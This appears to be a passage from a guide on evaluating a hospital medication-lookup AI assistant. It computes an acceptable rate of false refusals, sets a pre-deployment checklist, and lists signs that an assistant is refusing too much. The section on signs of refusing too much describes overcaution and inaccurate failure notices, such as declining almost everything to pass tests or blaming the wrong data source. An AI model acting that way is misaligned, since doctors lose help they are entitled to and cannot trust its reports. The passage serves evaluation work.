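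The values used earlier set the limit for false refusals. Halting instead of giving a wrong answer raises the value of the result from −9 to −0.5, a gain of 8.5. A false refusal turns a right answer worth 1 into −0.5, a loss of 1.5. Preventing one wrong answer therefore justifies up to 5.7 false refusals. In the earlier example, the assistant made 2,000 lookups a day and gave about two misleading answers. Preventing both would justify at most 11 false refusals a day, or about 0.6% of the working lookups. If a wrong answer could kill and counts as −99, the limit rises to 6.6%. In an emergency with nobody to ask, where going without an answer counts as −5, the limit falls below 0.1%.

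Before doctors start using the assistant, the hospital should confirm that:

1. The software withheld the dose in every test case in which a check failed. A single exception means the code needs fixing.
2. For every other kind of question, the fabrication rate is below the limit in the table at 95% confidence, separately for each kind of silent failure.
3. The assistant correctly disclosed at least 95% of failures for low-stakes questions, where a vague notice costs the user a telephone call. For doses, a fixed message should bring this to 100%.
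4. There was no unfaithful refusal in 300 trials, including questions about medical records.
5. False refusals are below the limit for the stakes. To support 0.6%, the assistant needs 500 working lookups without one.
6. Accuracy with a working source is no more than one percentage point lower than it was before the developer added the safeguards.
7. The log captured every test case, and the person responsible has practised taking the assistant out of service.

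### Signs of refusing too much

An assistant can pass the second and fourth items by declining nearly everything politely. The hospital should suspect this if:

- The assistant declines about as often with a working list as with a broken one.
- It gives the same notice for every failure, or blames the medicines list when the stock database is down.
- Its supplier reports only a measure that counts every refusal as a success, as Feng and colleagues did.
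- Its refusals cluster in certain subjects or languages. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could make models refuse more often on topics about minority cultures or in languages with little training data, because models tend to know less about them.
- Doctors rephrase the same question several times, call the pharmacist more often than before, or stop using the assistant.

The last sign may not appear in the assistant's log, because a doctor who has given up on the assistant stops asking it questions. The hospital has to look for this sign in the pharmacy's telephone records or ask the doctors.
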